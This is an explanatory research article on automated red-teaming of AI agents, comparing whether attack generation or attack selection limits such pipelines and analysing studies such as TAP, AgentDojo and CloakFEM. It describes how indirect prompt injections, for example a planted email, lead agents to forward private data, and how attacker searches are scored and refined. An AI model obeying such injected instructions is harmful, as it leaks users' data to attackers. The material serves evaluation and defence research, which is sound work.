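# Bottlenecks in Automated Red-Teaming of AI Agents: Generating Attacks versus Selecting Among Them

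## How an automated red-teaming pipeline for AI agents works

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before a hostile person does. In AI, it is a search for inputs that make a model write or do something its developer wants to prevent. Human testers first did this by hand and still do some of it. In automated red-teaming, another AI model does most of the search. It writes the inputs, a program tries them on the system under test, and the results shape the next attempt.

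Every automated red-teaming pipeline has two jobs, generation and selection. In generation, a model or program called the attacker writes candidate attacks, which are inputs that have not yet been shown to work against the AI agent under test, called the target agent. In selection, the pipeline chooses which candidates to try, rework, or keep. When a search finds little, the attacker may have written nothing useful, or it may have written a working attack that the pipeline never picked. A better attacker fixes the first problem but does little for the second.

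### Tool-using agents and two ways to attack them

An AI agent is a language model that its developer has connected to tools, such as functions that read email, book a flight or run a terminal command, so it can act as well as return text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model receives a system message, which sets out its role and tools, and then the user's task. At each step it reasons about the current state, calls a tool and reads the result, until it completes the task. The model receives all of this text as one sequence. Markers label the developer's instructions, the user's request and tool results such as a stranger's email, but nothing in the model's architecture keeps them separate.

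In direct misuse, the user is the adversary and asks the agent to do something harmful. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 harmful tasks, which cover categories such as fraud and harassment and each require two to eight tools. The user may add a jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass the model's safety training.

In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user puts malicious instructions into content that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report, cites *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) for the term and explains why training a model to refuse harmful content does not solve the problem. An instruction to forward a message is legitimate in most contexts,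 so a model that never writes anything offensive may still obey it.

Shi and colleagues class a jailbreak as one type of direct prompt injection, but *Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by aim. It defines a jailbreak as an attempt to defeat the safeguards and a direct injection as an attempt to override the instructions in the system message.

Much of the research on injection uses two public test beds. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases, in which the agent receives a prepared tool response that already contains the malicious text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, set in simulated workspace, banking, travel and Slack applications whose contents change as the agent works.

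### What a threat model fixes

A success rate means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker may edit, see and query. Shi and colleagues define theirs by the attacker's control, knowledge and access. The attacker cannot change the user's prompt but can plant text in data that the agent may retrieve. The attacker may know what the user tends to ask and what type of secret the agent holds, but not the secret itself. While preparing the attack, the attacker has either black-box access, which is limited to the model's final output, or grey-box access, which adds information such as output probabilities.

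Hofer and colleagues also test white-box access, in which the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. They distinguish an attacker who knows the user's exact task from one who must write a single "universal" injection for many possible tasks. More access does not guarantee better attacks. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, their best black-box search made the agent carry out the attacker's action in about 45% of cases. GCG, a white-box method that uses gradients to choose adversarial tokens, reached about 24%, and it did roughly as well with random proposals instead of gradients.

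The threat model should also include the query budget, which is the number of times the pipeline may run the target agent. Careful selection matters largely because this budget is limited, since a pipeline with unlimited runs could try every attack it generated. Some evaluations also make assumptions that favour the attacker. For example, Shi and colleagues assume that the agent always retrieves the malicious content, though an agent searching a real inbox might not.

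### Where the methods came from

The basic methods date from work on chatbots between 2022 and 2024. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) used a three-stage pipeline in which one language model writes test questions, the target answers them, and a classifier flags the harmful answers. In the simplest version, zero-shot generation, the question-writing model works from a short prompt with no examples of successful attacks. Half a million questions written this way drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The pipeline ran every valid question, so it did almost no selection. When Perez and colleagues trained that model by reinforcement learning, which rewards questions that succeed, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Researchers call this repetition of one successful trick mode collapse, and it remains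 a problem for the trained attackers of 2026.

In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced PAIR, which replaces mass sampling with repeatedly rewriting a prompt. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker receives the prompt, reply and score and tries again. The main experiments ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for up to three rounds each, or at most 90 queries.

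*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which turns each of those chains into a tree. In every round, the attacker writes several variations of a prompt. An evaluator model discards the ones that look unlikely to work, the target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the replies and keeps the best prompts as parents for the next round. The paper also removed one part of the method at a time, which gave an early test of how much generation and selection each contribute. With GPT-4 Turbo as the target, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests, while a version that wrote only one variation per round succeeded on 48%. A version without pruning stayed within 12% of the full method's success rate but needed nearly twice as many queries. Writing more variations therefore found more jailbreaks, while selecting among them mainly reduced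 the number of queries. The test doesn't fully separate the two, because writing only one variation also leaves very little to prune.

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) sought varied attacks. They stored prompts in an archive, a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. In each round, a mutator model rewrites a stored prompt to fit a different cell. A judge then compares the target's replies to the new prompt and to the one already in that cell, and the more effective prompt is kept. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts worked against each of two small Llama models. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred pairwise comparisons to numerical scores because once a stored prompt reaches the top of a fixed scale, the judge can't score a better one any higher. Rawat and colleagues, who fault PAIR and TAP for attacks that lack diversity, point out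 that the grid covers only the styles and categories its designers thought to list.

### An email assistant, from scenario to report

In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user regularly asks an agent to summarise and categorise unread emails. An adversary who knows this sends the user an email containing an injection, hoping the agent will forward private messages to the adversary's address.

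An evaluator begins with a scenario, which fixes the user's request, the attacker's goal and where the attacker's text will appear. Shi and colleagues choose a type of secret (a passport number, for instance), the format of the retrieved text and the tool that could leak the secret. They then create 2,000 prompts, each with a different synthetic conversation and a different secret, so that an attack has to work in more than one case. Evaluators can also search for scenarios. *X-AgentRed*, a 2026 method for agents that use several services, picks combinations of services from a graph of tool dependencies and then writes scenarios for them. It revises the scenarios using the results of each run.

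Next, the attacker writes candidates. Hofer and colleagues, who adapted TAP to AgentDojo, gave their attacker a list of strategies, including false authority and social engineering. For the email assistant, one candidate might pose as an administrator's notice, and another might present the forwarding as part of the summary. Generation can fail at this step because the attacker is often a safety-trained model itself. GPT-5-mini sometimes returned an empty injection or one that warned the target agent about the attack. Changes to the attacker's instructions and the scoring cut empty injections from 37% to 2%.

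The pipeline may filter or rank these candidates before testing any on the target agent. It then places one in an email in a simulated inbox and asks the agent for a summary. A judge, which can be a program or a model, decides whether the attack succeeded. AgentDojo's judge is a program that checks, for example, whether the agent sent the email that the attack was meant to trigger. The attacker uses a score, the agent's reply and a record of any tool calls to write the next version.

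The last stage is the report, which commercial tools now also automate. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a red-teaming agent from the security firm Dreadnode that takes a goal in plain language, chooses attacks, runs and scores them, and sorts the findings by severity. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, one operator used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in roughly three hours. Somebody still has to separate the findings that reflect a real risk from those caused by a quirk of the scoring.

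### Four places where the pipeline selects

Some pipelines select among candidate attacks before the target runs. TAP does this through early pruning, while *CloakFEM* (Zheng, 2026) uses a separate selection agent that picks one candidate for each run of the target. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice because discarded candidates are never tried. They are also hard to prevent. Hofer and colleagues, for example, dropped TAP's filter for off-topic prompts after finding it ineffective for injections.

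Hofer and colleagues' search starts from three candidates and runs for up to five levels. Between rounds of refinement, it keeps at most eight candidates, then writes three new versions of each. A bad choice of which candidates to keep can look like bad generation later, because the attacker spends its effort improving the wrong text.

Shi and colleagues model an adversary who can submit only one attack, and they report the success rate of the best attack in the pool. They choose it by its results on the held-out test conversations, which a real adversary would not have. Their figure therefore describes the strongest attack the pipeline wrote, but does not show whether the pipeline could have identified that attack without those results.

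Hofer and colleagues' results on GPT-5, a frontier model at the time, show how much that last choice can matter. Attacks written for a single task and universal attacks succeeded at nearly the same average rate, 4.5% and 4.7%. But across four independent searches, at least one universal attack worked on 30% of the task pairs, compared with about 14% for the single-task attacks. The universal method is therefore better if the attacker can tell which attack to use on each pair, but about equal if the attacker has to guess.

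When successful attacks go into a benchmark or a training set, the aim is often a varied collection, and the single strongest attack matters less. To make training data for Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues showed a model earlier successful attacks and had it adapt them to new scenarios, which yielded thousands of diverse examples. The rule for keeping attacks also determines what later rounds can build on. Rainbow Teaming keeps one prompt per cell of its archive, whereas its successor *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt that passes a quality threshold. *AgenticRed* (2026) archives whole red-teaming systems instead of prompts and retains the best performers.

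### Why agents make runs dearer and partial success harder to grade

An agent's run costs more than a chatbot's reply because the model reads and writes at every step of the loop. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that one pass through AgentHarm's public test set of 264 tasks typically took 0.5 to 1.5 million tokens, or $1 to $4 with GPT-4o at September 2024 prices. A single pass is cheap, but a search makes many. Searches against agents can also take much longer. PAIR needed 34 seconds on average to find a jailbreak for Vicuna, an open chatbot, while Hofer and colleagues' adapted TAP needed about 0.6 hours per search against an agent, though the comparison is rough because the models and hardware differ. Hofer and colleagues ran four searches for each of 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal, or about 190 hours of searching for one target model. They then tested each resulting injection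 six times, because an agent that obeys an injection once may ignore it on the next run.

Grading also differs between chat models and agents. In chat, the hard part is deciding whether an attack succeeded. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with a panel of three human experts. GPT-4 agreed with the panel's majority most often, 88% of the time, but wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless cases, so they chose Llama Guard, which agreed 76% of the time and wrongly flagged 7%. Degrees of success are easier to distinguish in chat, since a mildly harmful reply ranks above a refusal.

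Injections pose the opposite difficulty. A program can check whether the agent sent the secret to the attacker, but the result is only yes or no. Shi and colleagues observe that a model can produce racist language in many ways, while few function calls would leak a particular piece of private data. They found that TAP's original method of scoring replies by degree of harm was not useful for injections. If every attempt scores zero, the search has no basis for ranking the failed candidates.

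Several projects have tried to restore partial credit. AgentHarm's rubrics award points for each condition the agent meets, such as calling the right tools in the right order. For injections, *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) measures how far the agent gets along a reference path of malicious tool calls. Hofer and colleagues had a model rate the agent's apparent intent to follow the injection from 1 to 10. The ratings gave their search more information, but only 52.3% of the attacks on Qwen3-4B that the rating model counted as successes passed AgentDojo's check.

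Intermediate steps show how far an attack got. In InjecAgent's data-theft cases, Zhan and colleagues found that a GPT-4 agent fetched the private data about a third of the time, and when it did, it sent the data to the attacker in 97.7% of cases. An injection that gets the agent to fetch the data has overcome most of its resistance, but a yes-or-no check scores a run that stops there as zero, the same as an outright refusal.

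## How to tell whether generation or selection is the limit

To tell whether generation or selection limits a pipeline, an evaluator has to run the candidates that the pipeline would normally discard, because the final success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose a pipeline ends with a working attack on 30 of 100 tasks, each of which pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal. On each of the other 70, either the pipeline generated no working attack, or it generated one and discarded it.

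The diagnosis uses a fixed pool of candidate attacks. The attacker writes the same number of candidates for every task, the evaluator runs all of them against the target agent, and the judge records which ones succeed. The selector then chooses from the pool without seeing those records. Running every candidate takes many more queries than the pipeline would use in practice, but one pool is enough to compare any number of selectors because the outcome of every possible choice is already recorded.

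### Coverage at k

Coverage at k, also called ASR@k, Success@K or pass@k, is the share of tasks on which at least one of k candidates works. It measures generation alone, since a working candidate counts whether or not any selector would have picked it.

An evaluator with ten candidates per task who wants coverage at five could simply look at the first five, but that wastes half the data and makes the answer depend on which five came first. The usual estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model. For a task with n candidates, of which c work, it is

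coverage at k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k candidates drawn at random are all failures. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 ways to draw five candidates, and 56 of them miss both working ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The evaluator computes this for each task and takes the average.

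Calculating 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 from the 20% of candidates that work gives 0.67, which is too low because the formula allows the same failed candidate to be drawn twice. The Codex paper shows that this shortcut consistently underestimates.

Coverage rises with k even if the attacker gets no better, so a coverage figure means little without its k. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. Over 90 independent attempts, the most that PAIR made in its main experiments, the chance of at least one success is about 60%.

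Attempts in real searches are rarely independent. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) automates attacks on production agents, and its attacker writes each attempt from the record of earlier ones. The estimator still describes a random draw from the finished pool, but it does not show what the pipeline would have found if it had stopped after k attempts, because the attacker had more information when writing later attempts. To measure that, the evaluator should count successes in the order the attacker wrote the candidates.

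Similar notation can also stand for nearly opposite measures. Pass@k counts a task as passed if at least one of k runs succeeds, so it tends to rise with k. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), a larger k means a stricter test of repeated success, so ASR(k) falls as k grows. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of number for an agent doing office work. The baseline agent passed 85% of tasks at least once in three runs (pass@3), but only 45% in all three (Pass³).

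### Random choice, the oracle selector and the recovered fraction

High coverage is of little use to a pipeline that can't find the working candidates. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small Llama model's coverage on a set of maths problems rose from 82.9% with 100 solutions per problem to 98.44% with 10,000. Majority voting and reward models, two common ways of choosing a final answer, barely improved with the extra solutions, and the larger of the two gains was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

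To measure this loss, the evaluator needs three numbers from the same pool:

- Random-choice success is the share of tasks on which a candidate picked at random works. For each task it is c/n, and the evaluator averages over tasks.
- Selector success is the share on which the real selector's pick works.
- Oracle success is the share on which an oracle selector would succeed. This is an imaginary selector that always picks a working candidate if the pool holds one, so its success rate equals coverage at n.

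No selector can beat the oracle on the same pool, and *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports oracle pass@K for this reason, as an upper bound on the selection methods it compares. The recovered fraction places the real selector between the two extremes:

recovered fraction = (selector − random) / (oracle − random)

A selector that does no better than chance scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

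Suppose two invented pools each have 100 tasks and ten candidate attacks per task. In each pool, 120 of the 1,000 candidates work, so choosing one per task at random succeeds on 12 tasks on average. The working candidates cover 40 tasks in the narrow pool, with three for each, and 80 tasks in the broad pool, with one or two for each. The selector succeeds on 30 tasks in both pools.

| | Narrow pool | Broad pool |
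|---|---|---|
| Random choice succeeds | 12 | 12 |
| Selector succeeds | 30 | 30 |
| Oracle succeeds | 40 | 80 |
| Recovered fraction | 18/28 = 64% | 18/68 = 26% |
| Tasks lost in selection | 10 | 50 |
| Tasks with no working candidate | 60 | 20 |

In the narrow pool, a perfect selector would succeed on only 10 more tasks, and the other 60 failures need better candidates. In the broad pool, selection is the larger problem, because the selector misses a working candidate on 50 tasks, while 20 have no working candidate. The final success rate is 30% in both cases, so a team that improved its attacker enough to move from the narrow pool to the broad one would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the new attacker was no better.

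The recovered fraction can be misleading on its own. Selection was harder in the broad pool, where on average 1.5 candidates in ten worked on a vulnerable task, compared with three in ten in the narrow pool, so a low fraction there does not prove that the selector is worse. The fraction is also unstable when the oracle barely beats random choice, because one or two tasks can then change it a lot. The number of tasks lost is a steadier guide to what better selection could add.

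*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) proves that this loss, the gap between the oracle and the selector, equals the share of cases where some options succeed and others fail, multiplied by the selector's error rate on those cases. The proof is for systems that choose one of several policies for each prompt, but the same arithmetic applies to candidate attacks. The loss is 40% times 25%, or 10%, in the narrow pool and 80% times 62.5%, or 50%, in the broad pool. Tasks on which every candidate fails or every candidate works can't be used to evaluate the selector, because its choice doesn't affect the result.

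### The swap test

These counts predict what a better attacker or selector could achieve. A swap test checks the prediction by holding one stage fixed and replacing the other. To test selection, the evaluator keeps the frozen pool and tries another selector, which needs no new runs of the target. To test generation, the evaluator keeps the selector and has another attacker write a new pool. If the new attacker raises oracle success but the final rate does not change, selection has become the limit.

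Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, ran a grid of this kind on ordinary tasks, the 89 command-line jobs in Terminal-Bench. At each step, a generator model proposed four or eight actions and a selector model picked one to execute. The grid crossed two generators, Qwen3.6-35B and the much larger K2-Horizon-375B, with two selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

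Without a selector, Qwen passed 47.5% of attempts and K2-Horizon passed 73.3%. With eight proposals per step, and results pooled over the two selectors, they passed 55.2% and 76.7%. Replacing Qwen with K2-Horizon raised the pass rate by about 26 points before any selection, while adding a selector raised it by three to eight points, depending on the generator and the number of proposals. Both selectors were more capable than their generators, so the grid doesn't show what effect a weak selector would have.

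In that grid, the versions with a selector used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens as the generator alone. Using the extra tokens another way, such as for additional complete attempts at each task, might have produced some of the same improvement.

Matching matters even more in red-teaming because extra attempts alone raise the success rate. Both pipelines in a swap test should have the same tasks, judge, number of candidates and query limit. Zheng's ablation of CloakFEM, for instance, caps every variant at 40 queries. Pipelines with equal query counts may still use different amounts of computation. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that auxiliary models, gradient calculations and longer responses all add computation. A selector that uses a large model to compare ten candidates may need as much computation as running several of them.

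Replacing the generator can also change how well the selector works. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which studies how to divide computation between writing answers and checking them, found that stronger generators more often produce wrong outputs that pass a fixed check. It recommends remeasuring the checker's error rates whenever the generator changes. In red-teaming, a better attacker might write failed attacks that look more like successes, and a selector that ranked the old failures low could rank the new ones high. The evaluator should therefore recompute the recovered fraction for each new pool.

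### What the diagnosis cannot settle

A task with no working candidate, like the 60 in the narrow pool, may mean that the attacker is weak or that the target is robust. If a candidate from human testers or a different attacker model works, the original attacker missed something. If all the added candidates fail, the target may be robust, or all the attackers may have missed the same weakness. Oracle success is therefore at best a lower bound on how vulnerable the target is.

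When running the target is cheap enough to try every attack in the pool, selection affects only the number of queries. Five random tries per task would find a working attack on about 37 of the 40 vulnerable tasks in the narrow pool and about 51 of the 80 in the broad pool. The selector's single pick succeeds on as many tasks as between three and four random tries per task would in the narrow pool, and between two and three in the broad pool. Whether that saving justifies building a selector depends on how much each run costs.

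*AutoRedClaw* (2026), a pipeline for testing agents like OpenClaw, suggests that generating candidate attacks has become cheap. The number of successful attacks kept rising steadily over 1,500 generated samples, at a generation cost of at most $0.10 per success. That figure covers only writing the attacks, so running them all may still be too expensive. Even if test runs are cheap, selection still matters to an adversary who gets one real attempt, as in Shi and colleagues' threat model.

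Generation and selection also interact. In a search such as TAP, an early selection mistake can look like weak generation in a pool frozen at the end of the search. An evaluator can reduce this problem by freezing a pool at every round or by rerunning the whole search with a different selector.

Finally, all of these figures rest on noisy measurements of success. Noise affects the oracle most because it takes the best result in the pool, including any candidate that worked once by luck. As a result, no selector may be able to close part of the apparent gap between the oracle and a real selector.

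### Three precedents from ordinary agent work

The next three studies measured agents solving puzzles, working in a terminal and doing office tasks. None involved red-teaming, so their percentages don't show how often attacks succeed. They are useful here because each measures generation and selection separately, and their results differ on which is the limit.

*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) found that generation was the limit. In each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Moghe and Chin used 400 of the puzzles and an open model, DeepSeek V3.2. Five "explorer" agents studied the examples and wrote notes, and five more agents each used the notes to write a program. The selector ranked the programs by how many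 example pairs they reproduced, merged any that gave the same answer for the new grid, and submitted the top two.

A program picked at random was right on 46.40% of the puzzles. The selector's first choice was right on 54.75%, and at least one of its two submissions was right on 57.50%. Moghe and Chin report that 57.50% is about 95% of the ceiling, the share of puzzles with at least one correct program among the five.

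That 95% is a share of the ceiling, which is about 60.5%. It is higher than the recovered fraction because random choice already gets most of the way to the ceiling. The selector recovered roughly 79% of the distance from random choice to the oracle with two submissions, and about 59% with one. The one-submission figure is the fairer comparison, since random choice also got only one try. The diagnosis holds in both cases. Perfect selection with two submissions would have added about three points, while nearly 40% of the puzzles had no correct program at all.

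Moghe and Chin then tested the diagnosis by changing the generator so that an agent whose program was failing could call in two fresh explorers, up to three times, and tell them which ideas had already failed. The selection rule stayed the same. The final score rose from 57.50% to 67.25%, and random-choice success rose by almost the same amount, from 46.40% to 56.21%. Since random choice doesn't involve the selector, the candidates must have improved.

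The test did not match budgets. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.25 to $0.62, although spending more on the old pipeline by adding program-writing agents had nearly stopped helping. Each result comes from a single run, with an estimated noise of about two points. Moghe and Chin did not run the new version with the extra exploration turned off, so some of the gain may come from other changes to the loop. They also did not try a better selector on the old pool.

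One puzzle shows how generation and selection can depend on each other. In the original pipeline, all five programs reproduced every example and then gave the same wrong answer, so no selector could have picked a correct one. In the new version, four agents made the same mistake and one, after calling for more exploration, found the right rule. All five programs again reproduced every example, and the correct one reached the final two only because the selector had merged the four identical wrong answers. The better generator would not have helped on this puzzle if the selector had kept duplicates.

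This selector could also check every program against the example pairs with almost no compute, an advantage that a red-teamer usually lacks. The closest equivalent for an injection is to run it on the target or on a stand-in that needs less compute.

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, found that selection was the limit instead. They studied methods that improve an agent by rewriting the text it works from, such as prompts or "skills" (written instructions for a type of task). A proposer writes new versions, and a selector keeps those that score better. Zeng and colleagues argue that these methods stall because the scores are too noisy to identify improvements, even when the proposer has written some.

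One experiment tested the proposer by having a model write 100 skills based on ten Terminal-Bench tasks, then running each skill 16 times on ten different tasks, for 16,000 runs in all. The agent's estimated score rose from 49.2% with one skill to 61.8% with the best of the 100 skills for each task.

Most of that rise comes from the luck described above. Zeng and colleagues applied the same calculation to simulated pools in which all 100 skills were equally good. The best of 100 still appeared to reach about 58.4%. The remaining 3.4 points reflect real differences between skills. Red-teaming evaluators could use the same correction to check how much of an oracle's lead is real.

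The test of selectors used 11 tasks and another pool of 100 skills. Most selectors saw one run of each skill, and the runs they had not seen determined which skills were actually better. Choosing between two skills by their scores on a single run identified the better one 49.7% of the time, about the same as chance. Language models that read the full record of the run did no better, at 45% to 49%. A larger pool did not help either. With all 100 skills to choose from, no selector did as well as an oracle would with fewer than five.

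The real differences between skills may often be small, in which case many of the comparisons were too close for any selector to judge from one run. The tests of proposers and selectors also used different pools, so their results cannot be combined into a single recovered fraction.

Another experiment by Zeng and colleagues comes closer to a swap test. They kept the same improvement method but scored each candidate by its average over 16 runs instead of by a single run. Over 16 repetitions of the whole process, the average final score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best result from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single runs, a mediocre candidate would sometimes get a high score by luck, and later candidates could not beat it. The improvement supports their diagnosis, though it took 16 times as many validation runs.

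Zeng and colleagues also measured how bad choices build up over several rounds. In 16 runs of two methods, SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, the methods' own recorded scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When they reran the same versions, the change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4. A red-teaming search that keeps its best-scoring attacks could record the same kind of false progress.

In *Reward Engine*, Feng and colleagues compared a selector with both random choice and the oracle, the two baselines needed to calculate the recovered fraction. Their agents did open-ended jobs that have no simple test of success, such as reconciling spreadsheets. The system first writes checks for each task. It then produces three candidates: one from the task alone, one that the agent revised after feedback from the checks, and one that follows a separate suggestion about method. A panel of models ranks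 them using the files and the results of the checks. The selector keeps the first candidate unless another ranks higher and passes every check that the first one passes.

The oracle in this study picks the candidate that the benchmark's own grader scores highest. The selector has no access to that grader. The figures are average scores out of 100, not counts of successful tasks.

| Benchmark | Random choice | Selector | Oracle | Recovered fraction |
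|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy Bench Office (50 tasks) | 80.38 | 82.21 | 87.50 | 26% |
| Claw-Eval (104 tasks) | 89.11 | 91.47 | 95.10 | 39% |

The selector beat random choice on both benchmarks but missed most of the available gain. A better selector could have added up to 5.3 points on the office tasks and 3.6 on Claw-Eval, minus any part of the oracle's lead that came from luck in the grading. Yet when Feng and colleagues ranked pairs of candidates by the share of checks each passed, the order contradicted the grader's less than 20% of the time. Good agreement on pairs therefore doesn't guarantee a high recovered fraction, although the comparison is loose, because the panel made the actual choices and ties did not count as contradictions.

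Feng and colleagues did not compare their system with one that uses the same amount of computation for repeated sampling and a generic selector. They did compare their selector with the simpler rule of always submitting the revised candidate. Without examining the candidates, this rule recovered 10% of the gap on the office tasks and 31% on Claw-Eval. The selector's average scores were 1.11 and 0.50 points higher, respectively, but neither difference was statistically clear. Random choice is too easy a baseline when candidates come from sources of unequal quality. A red-teaming pool that mixes several attack techniques has the same problem, so its selector should also have to beat always using the technique with the best record.

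## CloakFEM: removing each stage of one pipeline in turn

CloakFEM (Zheng, November 2026) is an attack pipeline in which three separate language-model agents handle strategy, generation and selection. Zheng removed or replaced parts of it one at a time. Taking away the generator's knowledge weakened the pipeline most, and removing the selector had the second-largest effect. This order does not show which stage limits the pipeline, because the two changes were not equally severe.

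### The target and the three agents

In CloakFEM the AI agents are the attackers, and the target is ordinary engineering software. The finite element method (FEM) predicts how a part bends or a fluid flows by dividing it into a mesh of small pieces and solving a large system of equations. Many solvers start with a guess and improve it repeatedly until the error is small enough. The number of iterations depends on the problem, so someone could tie up a shared simulation service's computers by submitting a problem that runs correctly but takes far too long.

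Zheng measures success by amplification, the number of iterations the solver needs for the altered problem divided by the number it needs for the original. In the most extreme case, the solver went from 43 iterations to 247,367, an amplification of about 5,753. The score for each starting problem is the highest amplification the pipeline finds within 40 solver runs.

The attacker may change physical inputs such as shapes, materials and loads, but not the solver's method, error tolerance or iteration limit. A fixed program called the validity gate rejects candidates with broken meshes or physically impossible materials, before the solver runs when possible. It also rejects any run in which the solver fails to reach an answer.

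Each round of the search goes through the agents in order:

- The Strategy Agent receives the current problem, the results of earlier attempts and an archive of the valid problems found so far. It returns up to three moves, each of which names an archived problem to start from, the inputs to change and the direction of the change. It does not choose any numbers.
- The Generation Agent turns each move into specific edits of different sizes. In the ablation it could write up to four per move, or 12 candidates in a round.
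- The Selection Agent receives the candidates that pass the gate's early checks, together with the history of the search. It estimates how much each one would raise the cost and picks exactly one to run.

The selector is a general-purpose model with a prompt and was not trained for the task, although Zheng calls this last step "learned selection". Anything it learns during a search comes from the earlier results in that prompt. The agents' names also don't match the jobs of generating and selecting exactly, because the Strategy Agent does some selection when it decides which archived problem to build on.

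### What each removal cost

The ablation used 444 starting problems from one of the study's three sources and a GPT model for all the agents. Zheng ran each version once per problem, with the same gate and the same cap of 40 solver runs. The table gives the geometric mean, which suits ratios because a few enormous values can't dominate it. (The ordinary mean for the full pipeline was 127.38.)

| Version | Geometric mean | 90th percentile | Geometric mean of full pipeline, relative to this version |
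|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 4.91 | 188.13 | – |
| No solver feedback | 3.52 | 42.09 | 1.4 times |
| No Selection Agent | 2.70 | 17.66 | 1.8 times |
| Generator without knowledge | 1.24 | 1.46 | 4.0 times |

Without a knowledgeable generator, the search found almost nothing on most problems, and the share of problems with an amplification above 100 fell from 12.0% to 1.1%. The loss from removing solver feedback is harder to attribute to one stage, because all three agents use that feedback.

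Other changes mattered less. Replacing the Strategy Agent's choice of moves with an uninformed schedule caused a smaller decline in the strongest results. Removing a short primer on FEM had little effect, perhaps because the model had already learned the material. Limiting the Generation Agent to one edit per move worsened the average and extreme results but raised the median slightly, from 1.74 to 1.87. Removing the search's ability to select which archived problem to build on also worsened the average and extreme results, while the median rose to 1.94.

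Those differences between medians are too small to interpret. In two other runs on the same 444 problems, with two edits per move, the complete pipeline had medians of 1.93 and 2.05, although the second run had a longer time limit. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single run can mislead, using three methods that evolve programs with language models. On one task, the method that came last when each had a single run came first when each could keep the best of 40. The generator's large effect in CloakFEM is unlikely to be luck because it is averaged over 444 problems, but the order of the smaller effects is less certain.

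### More valid candidates, weaker attacks

Without the Selection Agent, 85.1% of the candidates that the solver ran were valid, compared with 74.9% in the full pipeline. The full pipeline still found much stronger attacks, even though its selector more often picked candidates that failed the gate.

A likely reason is that the problems requiring the most work from the solver lie close to ones it can't finish. In elasticity problems, for example, the work increases as a material approaches the incompressible limit, and the gate rejects any material at or beyond that limit. A selector that favors more work will choose problems near the limit and sometimes overshoot. A more cautious choice will usually pass the gate but change the amount of work little. Since only the best result counts, one large success makes up for several rejected runs.

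Zheng concludes only that validity does not identify costly candidates, and did not test this explanation directly. But the same pattern appears elsewhere in the study. On 680 problems, the GPT version of CloakFEM had a lower share of valid candidates than the DeepSeek version (75.2% against 81.1%) but a much higher 90th percentile (156.0 against 32.2). The pattern also holds for two of the conventional search methods that Zheng used for comparison. OnePlusOne produced valid candidates more often than evolutionary search (63.9% against 48.2%), but its 90th percentile was lower (1.81 against 6.47).

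The elasticity attacks also seem to exploit the physics more than a flaw in one program. When Zheng replayed 45 of them in other solvers, 42 still worked, including every one that pushed a material towards the incompressible limit.

### Why the largest loss need not mark the bottleneck

An ablation is a swap test in which the replacement is always worse. It measures how much the pipeline loses when a stage breaks, but a team deciding what to work on needs to know how much the pipeline would gain from improving that stage. Breaking the generator will hurt any pipeline, even one that could gain more from a better selector because its current one regularly discards excellent candidates.

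The two main removals also differed in severity. One took away all the generator's knowledge of the problem, which left the search near the minimum score of 1, the score for finding nothing and keeping the original problem. The other removed the Selection Agent but kept the knowledgeable generator, which ranks its own candidates. Zheng does not specify what chose among the candidates without the selector. In normal operation, when the Selection Agent gives an unusable answer, the pipeline falls back on the Strategy Agent's priorities and then the Generation Agent's preferences. If the ablation used the same rule, it compared two informed ways of choosing, and selection as a whole contributes more than the table suggests.

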